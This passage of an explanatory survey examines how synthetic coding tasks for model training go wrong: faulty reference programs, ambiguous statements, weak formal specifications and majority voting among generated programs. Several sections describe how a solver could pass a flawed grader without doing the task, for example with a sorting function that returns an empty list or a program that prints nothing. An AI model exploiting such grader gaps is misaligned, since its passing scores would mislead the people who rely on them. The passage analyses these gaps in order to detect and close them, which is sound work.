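Whether only the program or only the statement is wrong depends on what the proposer meant, but the solver sees the same text and faces the same test either way. Comparing the statement with the program on [5, 5, 3] shows that they disagree, but not which one to correct. If the proposer wanted 5 and the system changes the program to return 3, the statement and program will agree but both be wrong. Discarding the task is safer, because no later comparison between the two would find that error.

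Comparing a reader's answer with the program's output can easily miss an ambiguous problem statement. If the statement doesn't say whether to sort a list, and both the reader and the program sort it, their answers will agree. The ambiguity shows up only when readers give different answers.

If the problem statement and the reference program share an error, comparing them won't reveal it. Finding it takes outside information, such as the sample outputs published with a contest problem, or a person who knows what the task was for. This kind of error may do less harm in training. If the proposer was only inventing exercises, the solver still practised a valid one and was graded fairly. The error matters more when somebody chose the task to teach a particular skill.

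### How often are reference programs wrong?

People also write faulty reference programs. HumanEval, a 2021 benchmark, has 164 short, hand-written Python tasks, each with a description, a reference program and a few tests. For *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues rewrote all the reference programs and compared their outputs with those of the originals on many generated inputs. They found defects in 18 of the originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The slow programs still compute the right value, so 15 of the 164 (9%) could produce a wrong expected output.

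One of the faulty programs checks whether a date is valid. It contains this condition for rejecting a date:

```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

The author meant to reject day numbers below 1 or above 30 in the four 30-day months. But Python groups `and` before `or`, so `day > 30` applies to every month, and the program rejects December 31, 1999, which the description correctly treats as valid. None of the original tests revealed the error, although it affects the last day of seven months.

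Liu and colleagues also point out that many descriptions don't specify which inputs are allowed or how to handle errors, so a capable model can fail by reading the task differently from whoever wrote the tests. Liu's team wrote explicit input conditions, such as "n must be above 0", for 83 of the 164 tasks. Some of these conditions may only have restated the description, so 83 isn't a count of the vague ones.

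In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had a model create new contest problems by changing the conditions of existing Codeforces problems. The model wrote a statement and an efficient reference program for each new problem. Expert contest programmers judged the results, and 86% of the reference programs were correct before any filtering.

*X-Coder* determines expected outputs by a vote among several programs. In the paper's manual check of 150 randomly chosen synthetic tasks, reviewers judged 10.0% of the tasks to be poorly defined, 12.7% of the reference programs to be wrong, and 12.7% of the tasks to have wrong expected outputs.

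Underspecified tasks, rather than misread problems, caused 94% of the incorrect outputs. These tasks asked for a function but didn't specify how the program should read its input or print its result, so the candidate programs printed nothing and the system stored an empty expected output. Presumably, any solver whose program also printed nothing would pass such a test, whatever its function computed. The researchers added a filter that rejects these tasks before they build the final training set.

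They also ran their selection method on 500 existing problems with 20 trusted tests each. They report a 7.85% error rate for the selected reference programs, but this is the share of individual tests that the programs failed. The share of programs that failed at least one test was 15%, which is more relevant when a solver has to pass every test.

| Tasks | Who wrote the reference programs | How researchers measured errors | Faulty reference programs |
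| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, 164 tasks | People | Liu and colleagues rewrote and compared every program | 11% |
| New contest problems, unfiltered | A model | Experts judged the problems for Zhou and colleagues | 14% |
| New contest problems, filtered | A model | The same | 6% |
| Synthetic tasks in *X-Coder*, sample of 150 | Models | Manual review | 12.7% |
| Existing problems in *X-Coder*, sample of 500 | Models | 20 trusted tests per problem | 15% |

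These rates are similar, but they don't show that models write reference programs as reliably as people do. HumanEval consists of short functions, while the other rows mostly cover harder contest problems. The methods also differ, and 20 tests will miss some faults that a full rewrite would reveal. A rate estimated from 150 tasks is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

Models can also add requirements that the statement doesn't contain. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model wrote test suites for HumanEval+, the corrected and extended version of HumanEval. One task is to split a string into groups of parentheses, and its description doesn't mention malformed input. The model's tests required the function to raise an error on malformed input, so the benchmark's own solution failed them.

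The benchmark's solution failed 115 of the 164 test suites (70%) because an expected result didn't match, and another 15 suites failed with a runtime error. The paper classifies all 115 as over-specified, but its explanation also covers expected results that the model couldn't compute correctly. Running a reference program could have prevented some of those errors, so the 70% doesn't measure how often the model invented requirements.

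### Checking the statement's own examples

If a statement includes a worked example, a system can run the reference program on the example's input and compare its output with the example's. Suppose the statement for the second-largest task includes the example [5, 5, 3] → 3. `by_position` returns 5, so the system rejects the task.

Yandex ran code in this way for contest problems written entirely by a model, including the constraints, examples, and code for generating and checking tests. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the company's technical report on a language model, running the code removed broken programs, incorrect tests, and contradictions between problem statements and examples.

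The check works only if the possible readings give different outputs for the example. Here, [4, 1, 3] → 3 fits both programs. An author who hasn't noticed that the largest number can repeat is unlikely to include an example where it does.

The example's output must also come from somewhere other than the reference program. If the system fills in the examples by running `by_position`, they will always match it. *Absolute Zero* generates its visible pairs this way. Comparing them with the program again would reveal nothing, but they can help a solver notice that the message is wrong, as in the sorting task.

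If the model works out the example by hand instead, it may make a calculation error that causes the system to discard a good task. Zhou and colleagues mention that models still struggle to design flawless samples.

### Writing the program again from the statement

A more thorough check is to give a second model the statement without the reference program and ask it to write a new program. The system then runs both programs on many inputs and compares their outputs. Liu and colleagues used a version of this check to audit HumanEval, with people writing the new programs instead of a model.

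The inputs have to include cases where the programs differ. Five whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100 have a tie for the largest only about 2.5% of the time. If a system compares `by_position` and `by_value` on ten such lists, it has a 78% chance of finding no difference. With numbers from 1 to 10, the chance falls to about 7%, because ties are more common.

Zhou and colleagues therefore include exhaustive tests on small inputs. For the task of finding the second-largest number, there are only 27 lists of three whole numbers from 1 to 3, and the two programs behave differently on 12 of them.

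In their system, the model writes a slow brute-force program alongside the efficient reference program. A brute-force program tries every possibility, so it is usually simpler and less likely to be wrong. The system accepts a problem only if the two programs agree on every test that the slow one finishes in time. This check filtered out 27% of problems and raised the share of correct reference programs from 86% to 94%.

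If the 27% is a share of all the problems, which fits the other figures, the check removed most of the faulty reference programs but an even larger number of correct ones. Out of every 100 problems, 14 started with a faulty reference program, and about 4 of those remained among the 73 accepted problems. The check therefore removed about 10 faulty programs and about 17 correct ones, some of which may have failed because the brute-force program was wrong.

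This method is better at finding programming mistakes than misreadings. The same model writes the statement and both programs, so it may use one interpretation for all three. A model that thinks of the second-largest number as the next-to-last item in a sorted list will probably write a brute-force program that also counts repeats. A model that sees only the statement is more independent, though it can still make the same assumption.

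*X-Coder* has GPT-5 attempt each task from its statement. The researchers dropped about 36.9% of the tasks because GPT-5's program passed none of the tests, reasoning that such a capable model would fail completely only if the task was ambiguous or incomplete. Some of those tasks may have just been too hard. Zhou and colleagues found that about 4.2% of the problems their model wrote were both sound and too hard for it to solve.

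The filter also misses errors that affect only some inputs. Suppose the second-largest task has ten tests and only one has a tie for the largest number. If the reference program is `by_position` and GPT-5 writes `by_value`, GPT-5 passes nine tests and the task stays in the training set.

A stricter filter could require GPT-5 to pass every test. GPT-5 did so in a single attempt on 67.0% of the tasks that remained after filtering, so this rule would have kept only about 42% of the original tasks. Many of the discarded tasks would probably have been valid but difficult, and such tasks are useful for training.

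Even several reference programs can be wrong together. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) looked for faulty programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had accepted. It compared each program's output with the consensus of a set of reference programs, using only inputs that the statement allowed, and verified 589 faulty submissions to 74 problems. One submission returned 3 instead of 2 for the input 3 because it counted a value that the statement excludes.

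On one problem, the consensus of eight reference programs was wrong. The researchers discovered this when they judged the findings again using 200 submissions, and they withdrew all 123 findings for that problem. A training system that relied on the eight programs would have marked correct solutions as wrong.

Comparing more programs also helps with ambiguous statements, if the models don't all favour the same reading. Suppose 80% of independently written programs count repeats. A single new program will agree with `by_position` 80% of the time, and three will all agree with it 51% of the time. It would take 14 programs to bring the chance that they all agree below 5%. In practice, a model may choose one reading nearly every time, and then running it again will reveal little. Some systems also store the result that most programs return, as *rStar-Coder* (2025) does with 16 programs for each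 synthetic problem.

### Describing the program and comparing the descriptions

The comparison can also start from the program, with a model describing what the code does without seeing the original statement. A model or a person then compares that description with the statement. For `by_position`, an accurate description would be "sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item, counting repeated numbers separately". Comparing this with "Return the second-largest number" makes the ambiguity obvious, even if no test input contains a tie.

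A vaguer description would hide the disagreement. For example, the model could reasonably summarise `by_position` as "returns the second-largest number", which matches the original statement word for word. Function names and comments can also hide a disagreement. In the "barcode" example, a model that copied the program's opening line would repeat its false description. Removing comments and replacing informative names before asking for the description would help, as would asking specifically about repeated values, empty inputs and other unusual cases.

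A system can avoid comparing two pieces of text by turning the new description back into a program. It would give the description to another model, run the program that model writes, and compare the outputs with the reference program's. A difference would show that information was lost or changed. This tests only the new description, so the system would still have to give the original statement to a model separately to test it.

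*Absolute Zero* already has most of the parts for this, but its solver can ignore a bad message and succeed by using the input-output pairs. To check the message itself, the system would need to withhold the pairs, but it would then reject messages like the one in the number-replacement task, which intentionally omits the rule so that the solver has to infer it from the pairs.

Having a model judge whether two descriptions match introduces another source of error. Zhou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between OpenAI's o3's and human experts' ratings of problem quality. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.71 with each other, and o3's correlated at 0.72 with GPT-4o's. The study used old models and didn't test whether they could judge if a program fits its statement, but the result is a reason to be cautious about treating agreement between models as confirmation.

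### What can human reviewers find?

A person can recognise that a task makes no sense even when the statement, program and tests agree. *InfoSynth* (2026) used GPT-4o to generate Python problems and ran each solution on its tests. The researchers then reviewed 100 problems from each dataset by hand to check that the solutions and tests were correct and matched the statements, which passing tests can't establish.

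*SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes a more extensive review of a benchmark for scientific programming. Reviewers went through the problems one at a time and ran each reference program on its own tests. They looked for wrong or irreproducible expected outputs, overly strict tolerances, and tests that depended on random numbers. They also marked instructions that were incomplete or contradictory, and conventions that the problem statement didn't specify. Whether to count or ignore repeats is one such convention.

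A second expert checked every correction, and the team redid those the expert couldn't confirm. After one correction, the team reviewed six later parts of the same problem again and redesigned their tests, because those parts depended on the one that had changed. Editing only the faulty program could have introduced new disagreements.

Reviewers can also miss errors if they see the expected output first. A reviewer who reads [5, 5, 3] → 5 may find it reasonable and not think of 3. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes a similar problem with lists of acceptable answers. A model had to list words that a dictionary defines as something that serves as a basis for making copies, and it left out "pilot", which the reference list includes. Judging each word on such a list lets a reviewer remove wrong ones, but it can't reveal a missing one.

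Asking the reviewer to answer independently avoids this. Yandex did so for its medical and legal benchmarks, where a second expert answered each question without seeing the first expert's answer. A third expert reviewed any disagreement and revised the question or answer when necessary. This corrected the original in about 20% of cases, often by resolving an ambiguity or adding a missing condition. These were factual questions, not programming tasks, but the method would suit a statement with a few difficult inputs. A reviewer who had to work out the answer for [5, 5, 3] would be more likely to notice that the statement allows two answers.

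The main limitation is the effort that review takes. *X-Coder*'s supervised training dataset has about 200,000 entries, so a review of 150 tasks covers less than 0.1% of them. A sample this small can estimate the error rate and reveal common faults, such as the empty outputs, but rare faults in the remaining tasks go uncorrected.

### What do wrong references do in training?

Training with a wrong reference program can reinforce the program's mistake when some of the solver's attempts already contain it. *X-Coder* trains with GRPO. In its standard form, GRPO calculates advantages as *Absolute Zero* does, but uses only the attempts at the same task.

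Suppose the statement specifies the second-largest distinct number, but the expected output for [5, 5, 3] is 5. Six of eight attempts correctly return 3 and get a reward of 0. The other two overlook "distinct", return 5, and get 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The wrong attempts therefore get an advantage of +1.73 and the correct ones get −0.58, so training makes the wrong reading more likely.

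Partial credit doesn't necessarily reduce this effect. If only one of ten tests has a tie for the largest number, the correct attempts score 0.9 and the wrong ones score 1. The difference is ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are again +1.73 for the wrong attempts and −0.58 for the correct ones. Partial credit helps more when scores also differ for other reasons, or when the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

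Zhou and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting correct programs harms reinforcement learning by punishing valid reasoning. They evaluated the tests in four existing datasets on 7,538 problems, using about 196,000 human submissions with known official verdicts. The tests rejected 25.8% to 46.3% of the correct submissions but accepted only 7.7% to 12.1% of the incorrect ones. They often trace the false rejections to inputs that break the problem's rules, so these figures don't show how many were caused by faulty reference programs. They didn't train models on the datasets to measure the harm.

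Some training evidence comes from Yandex's work on mathematics. The team extracted problems from web documents and had a model generate eight solutions to each. When the original document contained an answer, they tried rejecting solutions that disagreed with it, but this lowered performance. Many of the disagreements came from extraction errors, such as missing conditions in the problem, so the filter discarded correct solutions.

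Keeping solutions whose answer appeared in at least half of the eight attempts worked better, and changing the threshold made little difference. This result comes from training on written solutions, where a rejected solution is just left out of the data. In reinforcement learning, a wrongly rejected solution can also receive a negative advantage, which may do more damage.

As in the maths experiments described earlier, wrong references don't necessarily prevent improvement. *X-Coder*'s 14-billion-parameter model rose from 59.1% to 63.4% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench during reinforcement learning on synthetic tests. The researchers had already filtered out the most common fault, so this gain doesn't show how much a 12.7% error rate would reduce improvement.

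Ambiguous tasks can have a subtler effect by teaching the model to prefer one interpretation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gives the example of a Russian question about crows laying eggs, which could mean how many eggs they lay, how long incubation takes, or when they breed. The answer in the training data was the number of eggs, and the trained model also gave the number of eggs for a similarly worded question that was meant to be about incubation time. The model gave the breeding season when the team put one unrelated question and answer before the question, and gave the incubation time only when they put two.

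A solver could similarly learn to count repeats whenever a task contains "second-largest", if most of its training tasks used `by_position`. The Yandex team reduced the problem in its own data by rewriting the questions and answers in different styles and contexts, and the effect no longer appeared in the examples they tested. Rewording might not be enough for a programming task, because every version could keep the same ambiguity. Adding the example [5, 5, 3] → 5 to the problem statement would remove the ambiguity.

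## Can a formal specification or a checking program replace the written problem?

Many mismatches between a problem statement and its reference program come from ordinary language, so some systems don't use ordinary language to state the problem. Instead, the proposer writes the task as a program that checks answers, or as a logical formula that the solver's program must satisfy. The solver then reads the same text that is used to grade it. That text can still describe something other than the intended task, or require too little.

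### Programming puzzles

The puzzles that Haluptzok and colleagues had models write are functions that take a proposed answer and return True or False. Any answer that makes a puzzle return True is correct. Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote this one (slightly simplified):

```python
def f(x):
    words = ["Hello", "there", "you!"]
    return x == x[::-1] and all(x.count(w) == 4600 for w in words)
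```

It asks for a palindrome that contains each of the three words exactly 4,600 times. Codex's solution writes each word 4,600 times and then adds the whole text in reverse.

Solving a puzzle is like an abduction task whose output is always True. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer supplies an input, which guarantees that an answer exists. A puzzle may have no answer, so Haluptzok and colleagues kept only the puzzles that the model could solve.

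The researchers gave the model a sample from 155 human-written puzzles, and it wrote new ones in the same style. Filters removed about half of these, including duplicates and puzzles with a trivial answer, such as a whole number from −10 to 100. The model generated 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle, and Python checked every attempt with a one-second limit. The researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle and trained the model on them.

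They did this with three sizes of the open model GPT-Neo, and also had the much larger Codex write a dataset. The largest GPT-Neo has 2.7 billion parameters, and the table shows how many of 228 human-written test puzzles it solved within 100 attempts.

| Training data | Test puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 checked solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million of its own puzzles and solutions, checked | 20.6% |
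| 1 million from Codex, unchecked | 21.5% |
| 1 million from Codex, checked | 38.2% |

Checking the solutions more than doubled the gain from Codex's data. The unchecked set also included longer puzzles that Codex couldn't solve, so the two sets differed in more than correctness. A second round of self-training added little to the first, even though it used 40 times as many examples.

The checks didn't ensure that the puzzles made sense. When the researchers read a sample, they found some that "did not test what they appeared like they should test". One puzzle takes a list of triangles and a parameter called `side`, but compares `side` with the sum of a triangle's three sides. It also accepts side lengths of 5, 0 and 0, which can't form a triangle. Answers to this puzzle can still be graded fairly, but it teaches little about triangles.

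Puzzles work best when an answer is easier to check than to find, and counting words doesn't meet that condition. A checker for the earlier word-counting task would contain a line such as `n == len(set(text.split()))`, which repeats the faulty reference program. The solver could also copy the calculation out of the checker.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A puzzle checks one answer, whereas a formal specification describes how a program must behave on every permitted input. The specification's precondition defines the permitted inputs, and its postcondition defines what must be true of the output. For a sorting function, the precondition might be that the input is a list of whole numbers. An obvious postcondition, that the output is in order, would accept a program that always returns an empty list, because an empty list has no items out of order.

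The postcondition needs several additions before it describes sorting. Each row of this table adds to or tightens the one above, and the input is [3, 1, 3].

| Postcondition | An output it accepts |
| --- | --- |
| The output is in order | [] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same values as the input | [1, 1, 3] |
| It contains each value as many times as the input does | [1, 3, 3] only |

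A precondition can cause the same problem by excluding too many inputs. If it requires the input to be already sorted, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies even the last postcondition. If it contradicts itself, it permits no inputs, so every program passes.

A verifier checks the program against the specification by turning the two into logical conditions and trying to prove them automatically. The programmer usually has to help by adding statements such as loop invariants, facts that hold on every pass through a loop. A successful proof covers all permitted inputs, so a lookup table of known cases can't pass, though it might pass a few tests. But the proof covers only what the specification requires.

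### *Propose, Solve, Verify*

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used such a verifier for self-play in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. The proposer writes specifications for Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and the solver writes a program and its proof. Their example of a specification is a sorting function whose postcondition, according to the caption, is that the list is sorted.

Each round works as follows:

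1. The solver attempts every specification ten times, and Verus checks the attempts.
2. The system trains the solver on at most one verified solution per specification.
3. It labels each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's success rate.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled examples and writes new specifications at a requested difficulty.

The training uses only successes because Verus can fail to prove that a correct program is correct, and reinforcement learning could penalise such a program.

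Before the solver attempts a new specification, Verus checks it with a placeholder instead of a program. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. The check finds specifications that don't compile, but it can't detect one that requires too little because it doesn't test what the program does.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and two baselines. AlphaVerus prompts a model with 50 examples and does no training. The other baseline trains on verified solutions, as self-play does, but never adds new specifications. In the first two rows of the table, self-play started from 274 specifications in Dafny2Verus, a separate collection. In the other rows, it started from the benchmark's own specifications, without their solutions. The figures are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs for the trained models.

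| Benchmark | AlphaVerus | Training without new specifications | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, from Dafny2Verus | 6.5 | 11.0 | 25.3 |
| HumanEval, from Dafny2Verus | 7.2 | 11.0 | 16.2 |
| Dafny2Verus | 24.1 | 34.5 | 65.6 |
| MBPP | 6.5 | 3.8 | 36.8 |
| HumanEval | 7.2 | 5.6 | 19.1 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 9.6 times comes from the fourth row, where the trained baseline did worse than AlphaVerus did without training. The gains in the first two rows are smaller but more informative, because the model was not trained on those specifications.

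When Wilf and colleagues trained on all solutions instead of only verified ones, scores fell by more than half: from 65.6% to 31.8% on Dafny2Verus, from 25.3% to 11.3% on MBPP and from 16.2% to 7.8% on HumanEval.

These scores measure how well the model satisfies existing specifications. Wilf and colleagues don't report how many of the proposed specifications were too weak, and nothing in the procedure discourages weak ones. If the proposer required only that "the output is in order", the solver could write a program that always returns an empty list, and the system would add that program to the training data as a verified sorting function. The system would probably also label the specification easy and might show it to the proposer as an example.

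### How often do models write the right specification?

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn 581 Codeforces problems into Verus specifications. They compiled each specification into a program that accepts or rejects inputs and outputs, and ran it on known cases, about 230 per problem on average. Many of these cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs.

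The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right. GPT-5.3-Codex got 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 got 51.1%, and three open models got between 21.5% and 25.5%. The open models often wrote specifications that didn't compile, so their low scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus. Newer models would presumably do better.

Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly, all with one correct output per input, and the same model solved 153 of them (82%) in Python. On those problems, a reference program written by the model would have given better expected outputs than the model's specification.

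A specification can also be too strong and make correct programs fail. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with a task to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position holding the number is too weak, since it accepts position 3 for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], where the correct answer is 1. A specification that doesn't allow −1 for a missing number is too strong.

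Many weak specifications pass a test that checks only whether they accept correct cases. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% on such a test instead of 57.8%. It also missed errors when asked to judge specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones it had written itself (26%).

A specification can be too weak and too strict at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) shows a model-written specification for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The verifier accepted the function, but the postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so a program that always returns "A" would also pass. The precondition is too strict because it excludes valid inputs such as "+".

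*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) inspected programs that had passed verification in three languages, five from each combination of language and source. Roughly 9% of their specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among verified programs than in the benchmark as a whole. The same selection would happen in self-play that trains only on specifications the solver satisfied.

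### Testing the specification

A few inputs with known outputs can expose a weak specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes this method for 110 programs in the verification language Dafny. The verifier has to prove that the program is correct and that each test's result follows from the specification alone. If the postcondition requires only that the output be in order, the verifier can't deduce that sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3], so the test fails even though the program is correct.

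Finding the opposite errors requires negative tests, which the verifier should reject. Four of the 110 programs had a precondition that was too loose or a postcondition that was too strong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four when given the negative tests that had wrongly passed.

Those tests already existed, whereas for an invented task a model would have to predict the outputs and could get some wrong. Still, a few short examples would be enough to catch the empty list. A system could also adapt the puzzle filter by trying to verify trivial programs, such as one that returns an empty list. If one passes, the specification is probably too weak.

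Some audits look at the form of the specification instead. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes verified Dafny components whose postconditions used none of the concepts defined in the specification. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the postconditions are weaker, but reports the pattern separately because a single "verified" percentage would hide it.

### Optimisation problems with a story

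*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal specification but keeps the written problem. Its system, OPT-Zero, trains a model to turn practical decisions into mathematics. A proposer writes a formulation, a program that solves it, and a story that presents it as a real situation. The formulation defines the quantities to choose, a linear expression to maximise or minimise, and linear constraints. A solver sees only the story and writes its own formulation and program.

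Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, solves the proposer's formulation directly. The best value it finds becomes the expected output, so an error in the proposer's program can't affect the grade.

The proposer's reward is the product of three factors:

- **Validity:** 1 if Gurobi finds a best value, and 0 otherwise.
- **Code:** 1 if the proposer's program gives the same value to within 1%, and 0.3 otherwise.
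- **Structure:** between 0.2 and 1, depending on features such as the number of variables and how closely the limits connect them.

The solver gets 40% of its reward for its formulation and 60% for its program. Each part gets full marks if its result is within 1% of the expected value, and 30% of the marks if it runs but gives a different value.

Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 68.4% to 90.3% on 1,492 benchmark problems. StepORLM, which was trained on 50,000 examples from experts and GPT-4o, scored about the same (90.4%).

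In one ablation, Jiang and colleagues removed the proposer's program and the reward for it, and the score fell by 3.2 points to 87.1%, or about 48 fewer problems solved. Gurobi still supplied the expected values, so the score probably fell because the model had less practice writing programs. The same model is both proposer and solver, and writing programs as the proposer also helps it as the solver.

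Neither reward checks the story directly. The proposer's prompt requires every number in the formulation to appear in the story, but the validity check requires only that a story be present. The other safeguard is the solver, which attempts each task eight times. The system drops the task if the attempts all fail or all succeed.

The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the valid tasks. Some of these probably had misleading stories, though others may have been too hard, as in *X-Coder*. Another 32.3% had mixed results, which could also come from an ambiguous story that the solver interprets differently across attempts. Success on all eight attempts would be good evidence that the story matches the formulation, but the system discards those tasks as too easy.

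Comparing only a single number can also hide a disagreement. In one of the earliest stories, a company makes products A and B, which earn $5 and $4 per unit. A needs 2 units of material and 4 hours of labour, B needs 3 units and 2 hours, and the company has 120 units and 100 hours. The story doesn't specify whether the company can make part of a unit. If it can, the best profit is $177.50, from 7.5 units of A and 35 of B. If it can't, the best is $176, from 8 and 34. The two answers differ by less than 1%, so the grader accepts either.

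A solver can even omit a whole condition and still get the correct answer. In a later story, a delivery company has 100 units of a resource and can run at most 20 routes, each using at most 4 units. Together the routes use at most 80 units, so omitting the 100-unit limit doesn't change the best value.

In puzzles and formal specifications, the same text serves as the problem statement and the grader, so the two can't differ, but that text can still require the wrong thing. OPT-Zero removes errors in calculating the best value, but its story can still misstate the formulation. It uses a story anyway to teach the model to work from ordinary language, which puzzles and specifications don't do.

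## Does a vote among several reference programs give better expected outputs?

A system can have models write several reference programs from the same statement and take a vote among their outputs. The vote filters out mistakes that only a few programs make, but not a misreading that most of them share.

### How the vote works

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. One or more models write several programs from the statement.
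2. The system runs every program on every input.
3. For each input, the most common output becomes the expected output.
4. The system discards inputs, or whole tasks, on which too few programs agree.

In *X-Coder*'s formula for the third step, the expected output for input x is the value y that the most programs among A¹ to Aᵐ return. For 200,000 tasks, the researchers needed 1.6 million model-written programs and 24 million runs, or eight programs per task, each run on about 15 inputs.

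They also use the votes to choose one program per task as a worked solution for training. They split the tests in half and score each program on one half, with the largest inputs counting four times as much as the smallest. The published algorithm keeps the winner only if it also comes first on the other half, and otherwise discards the task.

### One input at a time, or whole programs?

A system can count votes separately for each input or require programs to agree on all inputs. Suppose the statement is "Return the second-largest distinct number, or None if there isn't one", and a model writes four programs. Program A is correct. B counts repeated numbers separately. C returns the only number when the list has just one. D starts its search at 0, so it fails on negative numbers.

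| Input | A | B | C | D | Most common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| [7] | None | None | 7 | None | None |
| [−1, −4, −3] | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

Voting on each input separately gives the right output every time, by three votes to one. Without A, it would still do so by two votes to one, even though none of the other programs is correct on all three inputs. If the system instead requires programs to agree on all three outputs, it discards the task because no two programs do.

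Voting on each input can also mix two readings of the statement. Suppose four of seven programs ignore repeats and three count them. The four win on a short list, but on a long list two of them run out of time and the other three win three to two. The test suite then follows different rules on different inputs, so a solver that sticks to one reading fails at least one test. Whole-program agreement prevents this by taking all the expected outputs from programs that gave the same answers on every input.

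In *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026), Launer, Hübotter and colleagues use a score between the two methods. They count how often each program's outputs match those of the other programs across all inputs, and choose the program with the most matches. In the table, A has six matches and the others have four each. They consider whole-program agreement brittle because valid programs may differ on a single unusual input. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) draws the same contrast with AlphaCode, which grouped programs with identical outputs and picked one from the largest group.

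### What would independent programs achieve?

If each program is right with probability p and the programs err independently, the chance that at least two of three are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.8, this is 0.896, and the chance that at least three of five are right is 0.942.

This formula counts the vote as right only if more than half the programs are right. The correct output can also win with fewer votes if the wrong programs all return different values. The last row of the table shows that case, counting ties as failures.

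| Each program right | 1 program | 3 programs | 5 programs | 9 programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 40%, wrong outputs all the same | 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 40%, wrong outputs all different | 40% | 35% | 66% | 93% |

With nine programs that are each right 40% of the time, the vote is right 93% of the time if wrong outputs never match and 27% if they always do. The case for voting therefore depends mostly on the claim that wrong programs produce different wrong outputs. *UCoder* (2025), which uses agreement to pick programs for training, assumes that correct programs produce identical outputs while incorrect ones fail in different ways.

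The value of p also varies between tasks. If a model always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 in the same way, its average is 80%, but voting changes nothing. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a related effect when a model judges the same criteria repeatedly. On about 20% of the criteria, the judge was right less than half the time. Its accuracy on those was 10.5% with one verdict, 4.4% with a vote of five and 0% with a vote of nine. The 0% was inevitable because the researchers used the same nine verdicts to sort the criteria, but the decline shows how voting can make a frequent error even more frequent.

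### Tests on problems with known answers

*X-Coder* tested the vote itself on 500 existing contest problems from the TACO-verified dataset, again with 20 trusted tests each. It had DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 write 4, 8 or 16 programs per problem and compared their most common output with the trusted one.

| Programs | Wrong outputs, all tasks | Wrong outputs, CodeChef tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
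| 4 | 5.61% | 7.20% |
| 8 | 5.27% | 7.20% |
| 16 | 4.87% | 7.20% |

Using four times as many programs removed only about an eighth of the errors, and none of the errors on problems from the contest site CodeChef. If the programs erred independently, five programs that are each right 80% of the time would give a wrong majority on 5.8% of inputs, and fifteen would do so on only 0.4%. Most of the remaining errors therefore probably come from tasks that R1 usually gets wrong. The comparison starts at four programs, so it doesn't show how much better a vote is than a single program.

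Using a second model helped more than adding more programs. On the same tasks and inputs, four R1 programs gave 89.91% correct outputs, while two from R1 and two from Qwen3-235B gave 92.55%. Doubling that mixed pool to eight programs raised the figure only to 92.94%. The four R1 programs scored 94.39% in the first experiment, so the choice of tasks or inputs may matter more than the choice of models.

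*rStar-Coder* labels its synthetic problems by whole-program agreement. QWQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes 16 programs per problem, and the system runs them on at least 50 inputs of varying size. If most of the programs produce identical outputs on every input, the system accepts those outputs and the programs that produced them. The researchers trust this agreement because they expect incorrect programs to diverge rather than reach the same wrong answer on many inputs. This is plausible when the errors are coding slips, but programs that misread the problem in the same way can agree on wrong outputs.

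They report 96.8% correct outputs on 3,150 inputs for 64 problems that experts had written. But here they took a majority on each input instead of requiring whole programs to agree, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the stricter rule used to build the dataset. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were correct. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of voting, because GPT-4o is also weaker than the reasoning model in the voting experiment and had to predict outputs instead of running programs.

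### Does the 5.27% error rate carry over to model-written problems?

*X-Coder* calls the 5.27% error rate acceptable and suggests that the method could transfer to synthetic tasks. But TACO problems are a favourable test, because people wrote them, contestants have worked through them, and some may have been in R1's training data. An ambiguous model-written task may not have a single right output.

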